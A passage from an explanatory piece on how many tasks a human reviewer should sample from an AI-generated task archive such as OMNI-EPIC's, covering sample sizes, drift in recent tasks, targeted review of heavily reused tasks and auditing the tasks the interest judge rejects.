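$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.05$ the result is 58.4, so the reviewer needs to check 59 tasks. Smaller archives need fewer reviews, because each acceptable task the reviewer sets aside raises the share of bad tasks among the rest.

| Share of bad tasks | Reviews for a very large archive | Reviews for an archive of 200 |
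|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 27 |
| 5% | 59 | 51 |
| 1% | 299 | 155 |

At ten minutes per task, 59 reviews take about ten hours and 299 take about 50. In a run like OMNI-EPIC's main one, which attempted 22 tasks, reviewing all of them makes more sense.

Reviewing 59 tasks gives only a rough estimate of the share of bad tasks in the archive, so finding one doesn't show that the share is 5%. Even finding three would be compatible with anything from about 1% to 14%. If the reviewer finds none, the share is probably below 5%, but only if the reviewer recognises bad tasks. A reviewer who notices 80% of them would need to review 74 tasks, rather than 59, to have the same chance of finding one. A tired reviewer might approve the rescue mission, for example.

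A random sample can also miss a recent change. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 tasks and the generator has begun to drift, so 20 of the latest 100 tasks are unwanted and all the earlier ones are fine. Only 2% of the archive is bad, so 59 random reviews have about a 70% chance of finding a bad task. Reviewing 14 of the latest 100 has a more than 95% chance. It also catches mistakes while they are easier to undo, because fewer later tasks depend on recent ones.

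Heavily reused tasks need their own review because a random sample could easily miss a bad one that affects many agents. If one bad task among those 1,000 supplied the starting policy for 100 later agents, a random sample of 59 would have only a 6% chance of including it. The builder can count how many policies descend from each task and how many prompts have included it, then have someone review the tasks with the highest counts. The estimate of the share of bad tasks should still use only the random sample, because the builder chose these other tasks for their influence.

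The tasks that the interest judge rejects should get a small, separate audit. They never enter the archive, so reviewing the archive cannot show whether the judge is rejecting good tasks. In OMNI-EPIC's main run, this audit would have meant reading one description. With a stricter judge or a list of approved task families, it may be the only way to find out which good tasks the limits exclude.
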